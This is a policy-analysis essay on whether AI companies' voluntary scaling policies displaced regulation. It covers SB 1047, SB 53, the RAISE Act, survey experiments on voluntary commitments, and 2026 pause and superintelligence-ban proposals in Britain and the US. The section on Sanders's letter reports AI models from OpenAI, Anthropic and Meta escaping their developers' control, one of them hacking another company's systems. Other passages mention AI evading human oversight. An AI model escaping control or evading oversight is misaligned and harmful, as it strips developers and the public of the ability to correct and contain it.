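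But SB 1047 also set a standard that a developer could not escape by writing a weak protocol. Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, and could not release a model that posed such a risk. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz put the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fines would be $10 million and then $30 million.

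### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature by large majorities, although opposition grew. The state Senate passed the first version by 32 votes to 1. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly approved the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day.

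These votes are strong evidence that voluntary promises do not generally reduce legislators' interest in binding rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published scaling policies by then, and all the major American developers had signed the Seoul commitments. Any loss of interest should have been visible in California, where many of these companies had their headquarters, yet three-quarters of the Assembly members who voted supported a binding law.

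Some of them apparently saw the promises as a reason to legislate. The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the requirements were not onerous because the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". They called the assessments the bare minimum to expect of "an industry claiming to have their best interests at heart". They opened their analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who did not believe corporate governance alone could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

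Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

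### Whether opponents cited voluntary commitments

Opponents of SB 1047 could have argued that companies had already promised to do what it required. The committee had itself made that argument easier by offering the reassurance that developers claimed to follow similar procedures anyway, but Newsom did not argue this.

| Argument against the bill | Its place in Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| It covers the wrong models | His main objection |
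| It ignores how people use a model | A main objection |
| It threatens innovation | Prominent; he warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" |
| National security is a federal matter | He rejected it, and thought a California-only approach might be justified |
| It would harm open models | Absent |
| Voluntary commitments are enough | Absent; he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" |

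The bill's defenders in the Assembly also answered other complaints. According to the committee's summary, SB 1047 would not create a licensing system, ban large models, impose exorbitant costs on startups, or put an unremovable off switch in downloaded open models. The listed opponents were mostly trade associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

The two best-known companies with scaling policies took different sides on the bill. OpenAI opposed it in August and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Having a scaling policy evidently did not commit a company to supporting or opposing regulation.

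Newsom relied on government experts, not company policies, when he vetoed SB 1047. He pointed to forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had just signed. Because the institute had no power to make companies follow its advice, a critic could still argue that the veto relied partly on voluntary restraint. But Newsom also had economic reasons for caution about regulating AI companies, since 32 of the world's 50 leading ones were in his state, and those reasons would have existed without any scaling policy.

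### What the veto implies for a pause

SB 1047 would have let companies keep training larger models if they took precautions that several had already promised to take. The governor rejected even this bill, so he would almost certainly have rejected a law that ordered them to stop. His objection to a threshold based on a model's size would have applied equally to a pause on training above a certain amount of computation, and a pause would have interfered far more with innovation.

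This inference is strong for California's governor but weaker for its legislature. The governor vetoed the bill after both chambers had passed it, so its failure does not show how much legislators would have supported, and nobody asked them to vote on a pause. Still, the bill's supporters took care to deny that it banned anything, which suggests they thought that even resembling a ban would lose them votes.

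Critics also reply that SB 1047 may have been mild because scaling policies had already set expectations. If companies had published nothing, Wiener might have started with licensing, and a compromise might have produced a bill as strict as SB 1047 was at first. This is possible, but licensing was an option for legislators throughout the period. The Blumenthal–Hawley and Romney plans both included it, but neither became law, and Romney's group dropped the licence before introducing its bill. SB 1047 got further than any other proposal in 2024, and it was also the closest to what companies were already doing.

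In the month of the veto, Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the policies, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that voluntary commitments could help by "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". California supports the claim about prototyping, because its legislators had working examples to copy and could say that compliance was feasible. Consensus was harder to reach, because the companies and the governor still disagreed about whether such commitments should become law.

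### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote it in 2025, based on recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a narrower, "light-touch" measure focused on transparency. Developers of the most powerful models would have to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and report critical incidents. But according to the committee's analysis, the bill set no standards for the protocol and only required developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks".

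| | Anthropic's first scaling policy | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a safety plan? | No, but it did | Yes | Yes |
| Must it follow the plan? | Only by its own promise | Yes, by law | Yes, by law |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The company | The company at first, but the law forbids unreasonable risk | The company |
| Is releasing a dangerous model illegal? | No | Yes | No |

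New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill included a ban, similar to SB 1047's, on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

As Anthropic's staff have pointed out, these laws are the clearest American examples of the stepping-stone effect. A company that ignores its published framework now risks a penalty, rather than only embarrassment as in 2023. The European Union's code of practice goes further, because officials can question a company's judgement about acceptable risk.

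Critics reply that such laws lock in a weak standard. Once a state requires companies to publish their own safety plans, legislators can believe they have dealt with the problem, and the industry can oppose stricter rules as a departure from the accepted model. New York's experience gives this argument some support, since California's milder law became the reason to soften New York's tougher one. Siméon Campos's complaint that scaling policies set no overall limit on acceptable risk also applies to SB 53.

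The reply is convincing that the standard was weak, but less convincing about why. California's legislators passed a stricter standard while scaling policies were in force, and Newsom vetoed it for reasons unrelated to those policies. Without the policies, he might have demanded some other form of transparency, or signed no bill at all.

The critics' fear about such laws came true in February 2026, when Anthropic deleted the promise to pause from its scaling policy. SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, required the company to publish and follow its framework but not to retain that promise in it.

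## Experiments on whether voluntary restraint lowers support for regulation

Politicians acted in 2023 and 2024 while AI companies were making voluntary promises, and there was no comparison group of politicians who had never heard of those promises. Researchers can make a similar comparison in survey experiments by measuring how much people want a law before and after telling them what companies are doing voluntarily. Experiments on environmental issues have found that voluntary action lowers support for regulation, as the preemption charge assumes. But in the most detailed of these experiments, the effect was large only when every company in an industry took part, and in September 2023 only one AI developer had a scaling policy.

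### Five bans and a fuel standard

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict laws with modest voluntary programmes in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked Americans about six proposed laws. For each law, they wrote a shallow and a deep promise that companies might make instead, both weaker than the law.

| Proposed law | Shallow promise | Deep promise |
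|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Require 60 miles per gallon from all new cars by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides, which may kill bees | Train farmers to apply them safely | Also refuse to sell them for crops that attract bees |
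| Ban plastic containers for packaged food and drink | Use at least 30% recycled plastic | Use at least 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut them by 60% |

Five of the six proposals in the experiment were bans. In each of these cases, companies offered to continue more carefully, and the researchers asked whether the government should still stop them. The experiment therefore resembles the choice between a moratorium and a scaling policy more closely than its subject suggests.

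Each person answered three times on each issue. The first question included a brief argument for and against the law and did not mention voluntary action. In the second, the person had to suppose that either all or half of the companies had made one of the two promises. The third kept the same promise but switched from all companies to half, or from half to all. Malhotra and his co-authors converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more support for the law.

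They put these questions to activists, voters and officials. The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The officials were two groups of government officials and their staff, 923 people in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

### How far support fell

Among the Audubon supporters, average support for the laws fell by 20 points when all companies made a deep promise, but by only 3 when half of them did.

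| Who promised what | Audubon supporters, all answers | Audubon supporters, first scenario they saw | Petition signers, first scenario they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| All companies, shallow | −14 | −17 | −13 |
| Half the companies, deep | −3 | −8 | −3 |
| Half the companies, shallow | −2 | −6 | −3 |

The number of companies taking part affected support for regulation much more than the size of their promises. A small promise from every company lowered support more than a large promise from half the industry, even though one of the small promises, 40 miles per gallon, was close to the average that federal rules already required.

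The order of the questions also mattered. Audubon supporters who had just considered an industry-wide promise were unmoved by one from only half the companies. The half-industry promise had somewhat more effect on those who considered it first. Their responses are the better guide to September 2023, when nobody had yet seen an industry-wide scaling policy to compare with Anthropic's. The 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined, but the published article says the effect appeared "most strongly" when all did. The published wording better fits the figures for the scenario respondents saw first, and it lets critics of scaling policies cite a small effect even when few companies take part.

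According to Malhotra and colleagues, relatively modest programmes dissuaded activists, voters and officials from seeking much stricter rules. The result for activists is relevant to the indirect form of the preemption charge, in which scaling policies reassured campaigners and advisers rather than the public. It suggests that even people who cared enough about the environment to join an organisation or sign a petition could be reassured.

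The evidence on officials is less directly relevant to a national pause because more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government. Only about 100 people in the first sample and 40 in the second worked at the federal level. Malhotra and colleagues found no substantial difference between levels of government in the first sample, but with so few federal respondents they could have missed a moderate one. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited completed the survey.

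A modest shift in opinion can decide whether a law passes if the contest is close. If 55 people in 100 favour a law and ten of them change sides, support drops by only ten points, but the law loses its majority. Critics can therefore argue that even a small loss of support for a pause might have been decisive. However, a pause had almost no support among the officials who discussed it in 2023, so the companies' promises could have reduced that support only slightly.

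### Laws that copy the promise

All six laws required more than the companies had offered. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, instead studied the case where the law would require a practice that companies had already adopted, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry.

Dana and Nadler tested whether people want a law less after companies act, because the problem seems to be under control, or want it more, because the companies' action alerts them to a problem that needs regulating. In two studies, they found that announcements by companies can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political leanings. They suggested that legislators publicise corporate endorsements when making the case for a law.

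The two sets of results are compatible if people judge a law against what companies have already promised. A law that matches those promises then looks feasible and fair, while one that goes far beyond them looks excessive. The studies differed in other ways too, so this explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits what happened with AI. California Assembly staff defended SB 1047 by pointing out that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. Nobody could have defended a moratorium that way, because no company had promised to stop unconditionally.

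If the hypothesis is right, scaling policies could have been both a stepping stone to laws such as SB 53 and a substitute for a pause. Their effect on support for licensing is harder to predict. Licensing would have built on the policies by turning the companies' tests into legal conditions, but it would also have given a regulator the power to refuse a license, which no company had offered.

### Whether people believe the promise

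Malhotra and his co-authors asked people to suppose that companies would take the voluntary steps, so respondents didn't have to judge whether the companies would follow through. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, examined that judgment in a survey of 1,564 people in Switzerland, where a national referendum on how companies should behave in other countries was being debated. About 60% of respondents supported state intervention to begin with. Self-regulation lowered that support, but the reduction was substantial only when the initiative was credible.

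The reasoning behind this result can be written as a simple model, which Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, sets out as

R = R(P(L), M(L)).

Here R is the public's demand for an additional government policy, and L is how much companies seem to be doing already. P is how effective people expect the additional policy to be, and M is what they think it would cost companies to do more. When L rises, P falls because less of the problem seems to remain, and M rises because companies have presumably taken the easy steps first. Both changes reduce R. But L depends on perception, so a promise that nobody believes should not change R.

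By this standard, AI companies' promises should have had a limited effect on the American public. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 9% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought companies' proposals for regulating AI were designed mainly to protect the public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* adds that people trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. These answers came three years after the pause letter and concern companies' proposals for law rather than promises about their own conduct. The public was less cynical in July 2023, when nearly half of those Ipsos surveyed trusted companies to keep their commitments to the White House.

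Companies have kept those commitments only in part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 of them scored zero, though some may have had good reasons to keep their security measures private. Voters and officials who found the promises reassuring in 2023 did not have these scores.

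In late 2019, Kolcava tested whether bad news about a voluntary promise would revive demand for a law, using a sample of 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read that retailers were voluntarily cutting plastic waste, or that car importers were cutting emissions. A third read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing, meaning that the companies were exaggerating what they did for the environment.

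The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts, but it hardly increased their demand for new laws. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were the most likely to become more supportive of regulation. One explanation Kolcava offers for the small effect is that the Swiss had already debated plastic at length and held firm opinions. Americans had much less settled opinions about AI, so they might have reacted more strongly to a similar accusation.

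This finding bears on Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. If the promise had lowered public demand for a pause, dropping it might not have restored that demand quickly, or at all. The absence of a public backlash would therefore be weak evidence that the promise had never mattered.

### Two industries that made promises

Canadian chemical producers founded Responsible Care, a broad industry programme, in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Congress still regulated the industry. In 1986 it required plants to report the toxic chemicals they released, and in 1990, with Responsible Care well established, it added rules on preventing accidents. But it did not overhaul its main law on the safety of chemicals themselves until 2016. Responsible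 Care may have contributed to that delay, but so may lobbying and the ordinary difficulty of passing laws.

In Germany, voluntary commitments more clearly took the place of regulation. In March 1995 the country's industry associations promised to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions, relative to output, by up to 20% by 2005. In exchange, the government shelved a planned regulation on the use of waste heat and agreed to give voluntary measures priority over new rules. A new government still introduced an energy tax in 1999, though with lower rates for manufacturers.

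German industry bargained to avoid a specific regulation, and the government openly accepted the exchange. By contrast, no government in 2023 had drafted an AI moratorium or offered to give one up in return for scaling policies. The closest parallel is the November 2023 proposal by Germany, France and Italy to replace the AI Act's rules on foundation models with codes of conduct. That proposal concerned an existing draft law, but it did not rest on any company's scaling policy.

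Economic theory also suggests that firms act to preempt regulation only when they face a threat of it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a firm that activists can boycott and a regulator that may or may not be active. If the regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to preempt public regulation. If not, it restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott. The published version finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Critics can take from this that companies have a motive to preempt the law, and that waiting to see whether promises work has drawbacks. But an AI company in 2023 had much more reason to fear licensing than a moratorium, so licensing was the more likely target of any attempt at preemption.

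### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change support for a pause or any other regulation. The closest is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, where Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. Reassurance can therefore change opinion on regulating AI, but these messages were about the environment, and a scaling policy reassures people less directly, by acknowledging a danger and promising to manage it.

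In a June 2026 poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered standards as an alternative. This 19-point drop is almost the same size as the one that an industry-wide deep promise produced among Audubon supporters, but the alternative in the poll was another form of regulation, not a promise, and adding any reasonable option to a question will draw some people away from the others. The same voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

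A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could tell randomly chosen people that one company, or every leading company, had promised to stop training if a model became too dangerous, and tell a control group nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they support a government pause and, separately, a law to make such a promise binding. Surveying legislative staff would be more informative than surveying the public, but they would be harder to recruit.

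### What the experiments predict for 2023 and 2024

Until somebody runs that test, the environmental results can give a rough prediction. The ranges below come from the Audubon supporters and petition signers, and matching each set of AI promises to an experimental condition takes judgement.

| Date | What AI companies had promised | Closest condition | Predicted fall in support for a stricter law |
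|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | Seven companies, then fifteen, promise the White House testing and security | All companies, shallow | 13 to 17 points |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic alone promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Half the companies, deep | Less than 3 to 8 points |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise thresholds and, in the extreme, a halt | All companies, deep | 19 to 21 points |

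The experiments therefore predict little substitution from Anthropic's policy before the Bletchley summit. One company out of fifteen is far short of half an industry, so even the small figure in the second row is probably too high. The experiments predict much more substitution after the Seoul commitments, which made one company's promise close to an industry standard.

The industry may have looked united at the Bletchley summit. Seven companies had published safety policies in the preceding week at the British government's request, and an official who skimmed them could have concluded that everyone was now scaling responsibly. But most of those documents were not full scaling policies, and they largely repeated the kinds of promise the companies had made to the White House in July.

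The July promises also mean that scaling policies can account for only part of the later effect. In the narrow counterfactual, where other voluntary commitments remain, companies would still have made shallow industry-wide promises. Scaling policies would then add only the difference between a shallow promise and a deep one, which was between 2 and 8 points among the activists. If people saw the loosely worded Seoul commitments as shallow too, that difference disappears. In the broad counterfactual, which removes every voluntary commitment, the predicted effect is about 20 points. The experiments therefore support a complaint about voluntary commitments in general much more than one about scaling policies.

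Nobody has properly tested the prediction for the months after the Seoul summit in May 2024. California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by three to one that August, but the bill largely wrote the companies' promises into law, so Dana and Nadler's results are more relevant to it than the experiment on bans is. Testing the prediction for a pause would require asking people the same poll question before and after the summit, but YouGov's series had ended in summer 2023.

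All these predictions also assume that people know about the promises. Malhotra and his co-authors described the programmes to every respondent, whereas most voters had probably never heard of a scaling policy. If one voter in ten knew about the Seoul commitments, and support for a pause fell by 20 points among those who did, average support would have fallen by 2 points, which an ordinary poll could not distinguish from chance.

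Experts, campaigners and officials did know about the policies, so the full effect is more plausible among them. But some of them had months to study the details and could hear critics' objections, while the activists in the experiment answered a few seconds after reading one favourable sentence. The promises also differed. A car that does 50 miles per gallon provides most of the benefit of a 60-mile standard as soon as it is on the road, whereas a promise to pause under certain conditions offers nothing to someone who wants training to stop now. That may be why scaling policies won over moderates in the AI safety community but not the people already campaigning for a halt.

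## Pause proposals in Parliament and Congress once scaling policies were in force

Demands for a pause grew while companies were still promising to stop when necessary, which suggests that scaling policies were not holding those demands back. By late 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Much of the British activity came before February 2026, while Anthropic's promise to pause was still in its policy.

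A call to ban superintelligence counts as a call for a pause because the ban would stop companies from training AI beyond a stated level. Such a ban is easier for a politician to support than the halt proposed in the 2023 pause letter, because it would not necessarily delay any company's next product.

### Control AI's campaign in Parliament

Control AI, which had campaigned against scaling policies at Bletchley, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, fifteen months after Anthropic published the first such policy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared Control AI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. Both belong to a group that works with Control AI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

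By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had reportedly signed Control AI's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. They held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign then signed. Control AI recruited parliamentarians about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign described as the closest comparison, which recruited about 45 a year.

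The statement warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. It does not ask for a pause, so a politician could sign it and still oppose one. The 125 signatures are therefore better evidence of demand for stricter law than of demand for a pause.

### The House of Lords debates a moratorium

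Questions in the Lords came closer to a pause proposal in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, asked about plans for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". He thanked Control AI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

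Hunt's request was milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. Church Times reported that he urged the government to consider safeguards that would allow superintelligence to be developed only in a safe and controllable way, and to seek international agreement on them. In his article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that Britain did not have to "sacrifice growth by imposing sweeping regulations". Another peer, quoted by Westminster Brief, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president.

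In this debate, the demand reached the second step of the traction scale, endorsement by an official. It could go no higher that day because the Lords do not vote after short debates of this kind.

Ministers rejected the call for a moratorium on AI superintelligence. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the government answered that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. On 3 February, Lord Leong told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary, but "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

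Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said later that a pause would leave "this powerful technology to be exploited by other nations". Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, replied in the group's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. He wanted Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, to lead the way to an international agreement.

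Rishi Sunak cited innovation in 2023, and American officials cited foreign rivals. Two and a half years later, their successors were giving the same reasons, without mentioning company policies. On 20 May 2026, an MP asked whether "reliance on voluntary commitments" was insufficient. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his answer with existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots, rather than a defence of the commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

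Lobbying may explain some of the government's resistance. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and Control AI. The meetings do not prove influence, but they gave companies many chances to argue against a halt, whether or not those companies had scaling policies.

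### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent co-sponsored it. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. A minister who used the power would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

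Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that this "kill switch" would cover "the development of superintelligent AI that is utilising UK data centres", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The amendment's text is narrower. An emergency exists only if an AI system has helped to compromise important computer networks in a way that poses a catastrophic risk, and if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can already use that system. Even a dangerous model would apparently not qualify while still in training. The amendment mentions superintelligence only as a subject for the government's six-monthly reports on possible emergencies.

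NC12 was therefore an emergency power over AI in use, not a pause proposal. The Commons considered it on 16 June alongside many other amendments, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. MPs voted on three amendments, none of them NC12, and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then passed the Commons.

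Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Control AI drafted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would ban the development of AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the precursors of such systems and create new criminal offences. The bill puts a pause demand on the third step, but it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

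### Data centres and evaluations in Congress

In the United States, Josh Hawley, who had asked witnesses in 2023 about a six-month moratorium, introduced a bill in September 2025 to have the government evaluate the most advanced AI systems, with special attention to projects approaching superintelligence. The bill would not halt those projects. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one co-sponsor from each party and no progress beyond referral to a committee.

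On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the first prominent AI moratorium bill in Congress. It would stop the construction and expansion of AI data centres until Congress set national rules on safety, jobs, electricity costs, pollution and labour standards. A month later the bill had no co-sponsors, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

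This bill would have let companies keep training more powerful models in their existing data centres, so it was not a pause demand. A long freeze on construction would still have slowed training eventually by limiting computing power. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the conditions for lifting the freeze extended beyond data centres to government review and approval of AI products.

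### Sanders's letter and the superintelligence bill

Sanders turned his attention to AI training in August, after several alarming incidents. In July, an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar escapes. Researchers had also used AI to create new viruses.

On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He accused them of betraying their own commitments and quoted three:

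- Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures fell behind;
- Meta's statement of 2025 that it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risks it could not reduce;
- OpenAI's statement of the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

"In the interest of humanity, stand by your words," one senator wrote. "Pause AI development." He warned that if the companies did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would. The 2023 pause letter had also asked companies to stop and governments to step in if the companies refused.

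Twenty-four days later, on 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* contains two separate halts, one of which is a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence broadly. An AI system would qualify if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would begin at human level. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

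The other halt is a temporary pause on all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The 2023 letter had no such end condition. After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

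Few others in Washington went as far as Sanders and Casar. On the day they announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced one that would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. A month earlier, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats had complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable. They wanted clearer oversight and did not propose a pause (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

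Even some allies did not fully support the bill. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Casar and Sanders for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". When the letter came out, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* had already called such legislation unlikely to pass in the current Congress. By early December no committee or chamber appears to have voted on the bill, or on any other federal proposal to halt training.

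| Country | Proposal | What it would stop | Highest step for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Control AI's statement | Nothing; it asks for binding regulation | None |
| Britain | Lord Hunt's debate | Development of superintelligence, by international agreement | Endorsed |
| Britain | NC12 | Data centres or AI systems in use, during an emergency | None |
| Britain | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Development of superintelligence | Tabled |
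| United States | Hawley's evaluation bill | Nothing | None |
| United States | Data centre moratorium | Construction | None |
| United States | Sanders's letter | Advanced AI development, by the companies' own decision | Endorsed |
| United States | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development until rules exist | Tabled |

### How Anthropic loosened its promises

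Anthropic had been relaxing parts of its policy well before 2026, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records three examples. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between regular rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first put level 3 safeguards into effect, it decided that level 3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. All three revisions kept the central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

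The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

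The new policy still promises to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to continue.

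Anthropic also gave a reason that bears on the stepping-stone effect. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to act, but it found the results too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial left the question open, so the thresholds did not give officials a point at which they could agree it was time to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if one company slowed down amid this uncertainty, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

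No legislator appears to have cited the February revision as a reason to act. The Lords debates came before it. Sobel tabled NC12 three weeks after it, but his explanatory statement refers only to emergencies. Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise 167 days after the company had dropped it, without mentioning the change. His complaint, both then and in the announcement of his bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was that the companies had broken their promises. Casar came closest to criticizing scaling policies in general. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

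### What moved legislators

The growth in demand had several possible causes, and they fit the British and American cases differently.

Faster AI progress and the accidents that came with it best explain what happened in Congress. Sanders's letter begins with the escaped models and the new viruses, and he demanded a pause within weeks of learning about them. The July escape also alarmed British politicians. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update after the incident. But the accidents cannot explain the Lords debates, which came six months earlier.

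Organised advocacy explains more of the British case. Control AI briefed the parliamentarians, supported Hunt, contributed to NC12 and drafted Sobel's bill. It did most of this while Anthropic's promise was in force, so the promise did not make parliamentarians unwilling to listen. Anthropic's earlier revisions may already have weakened trust in its policy, but the changes were technical and few parliamentarians are likely to have followed them.

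Concern about jobs and electricity costs explains much of the data centre bill, whose conditions cover both. It explains less of the superintelligence bill, although Sanders sponsored both bills. Casar was careful to say that the pause would not cover all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

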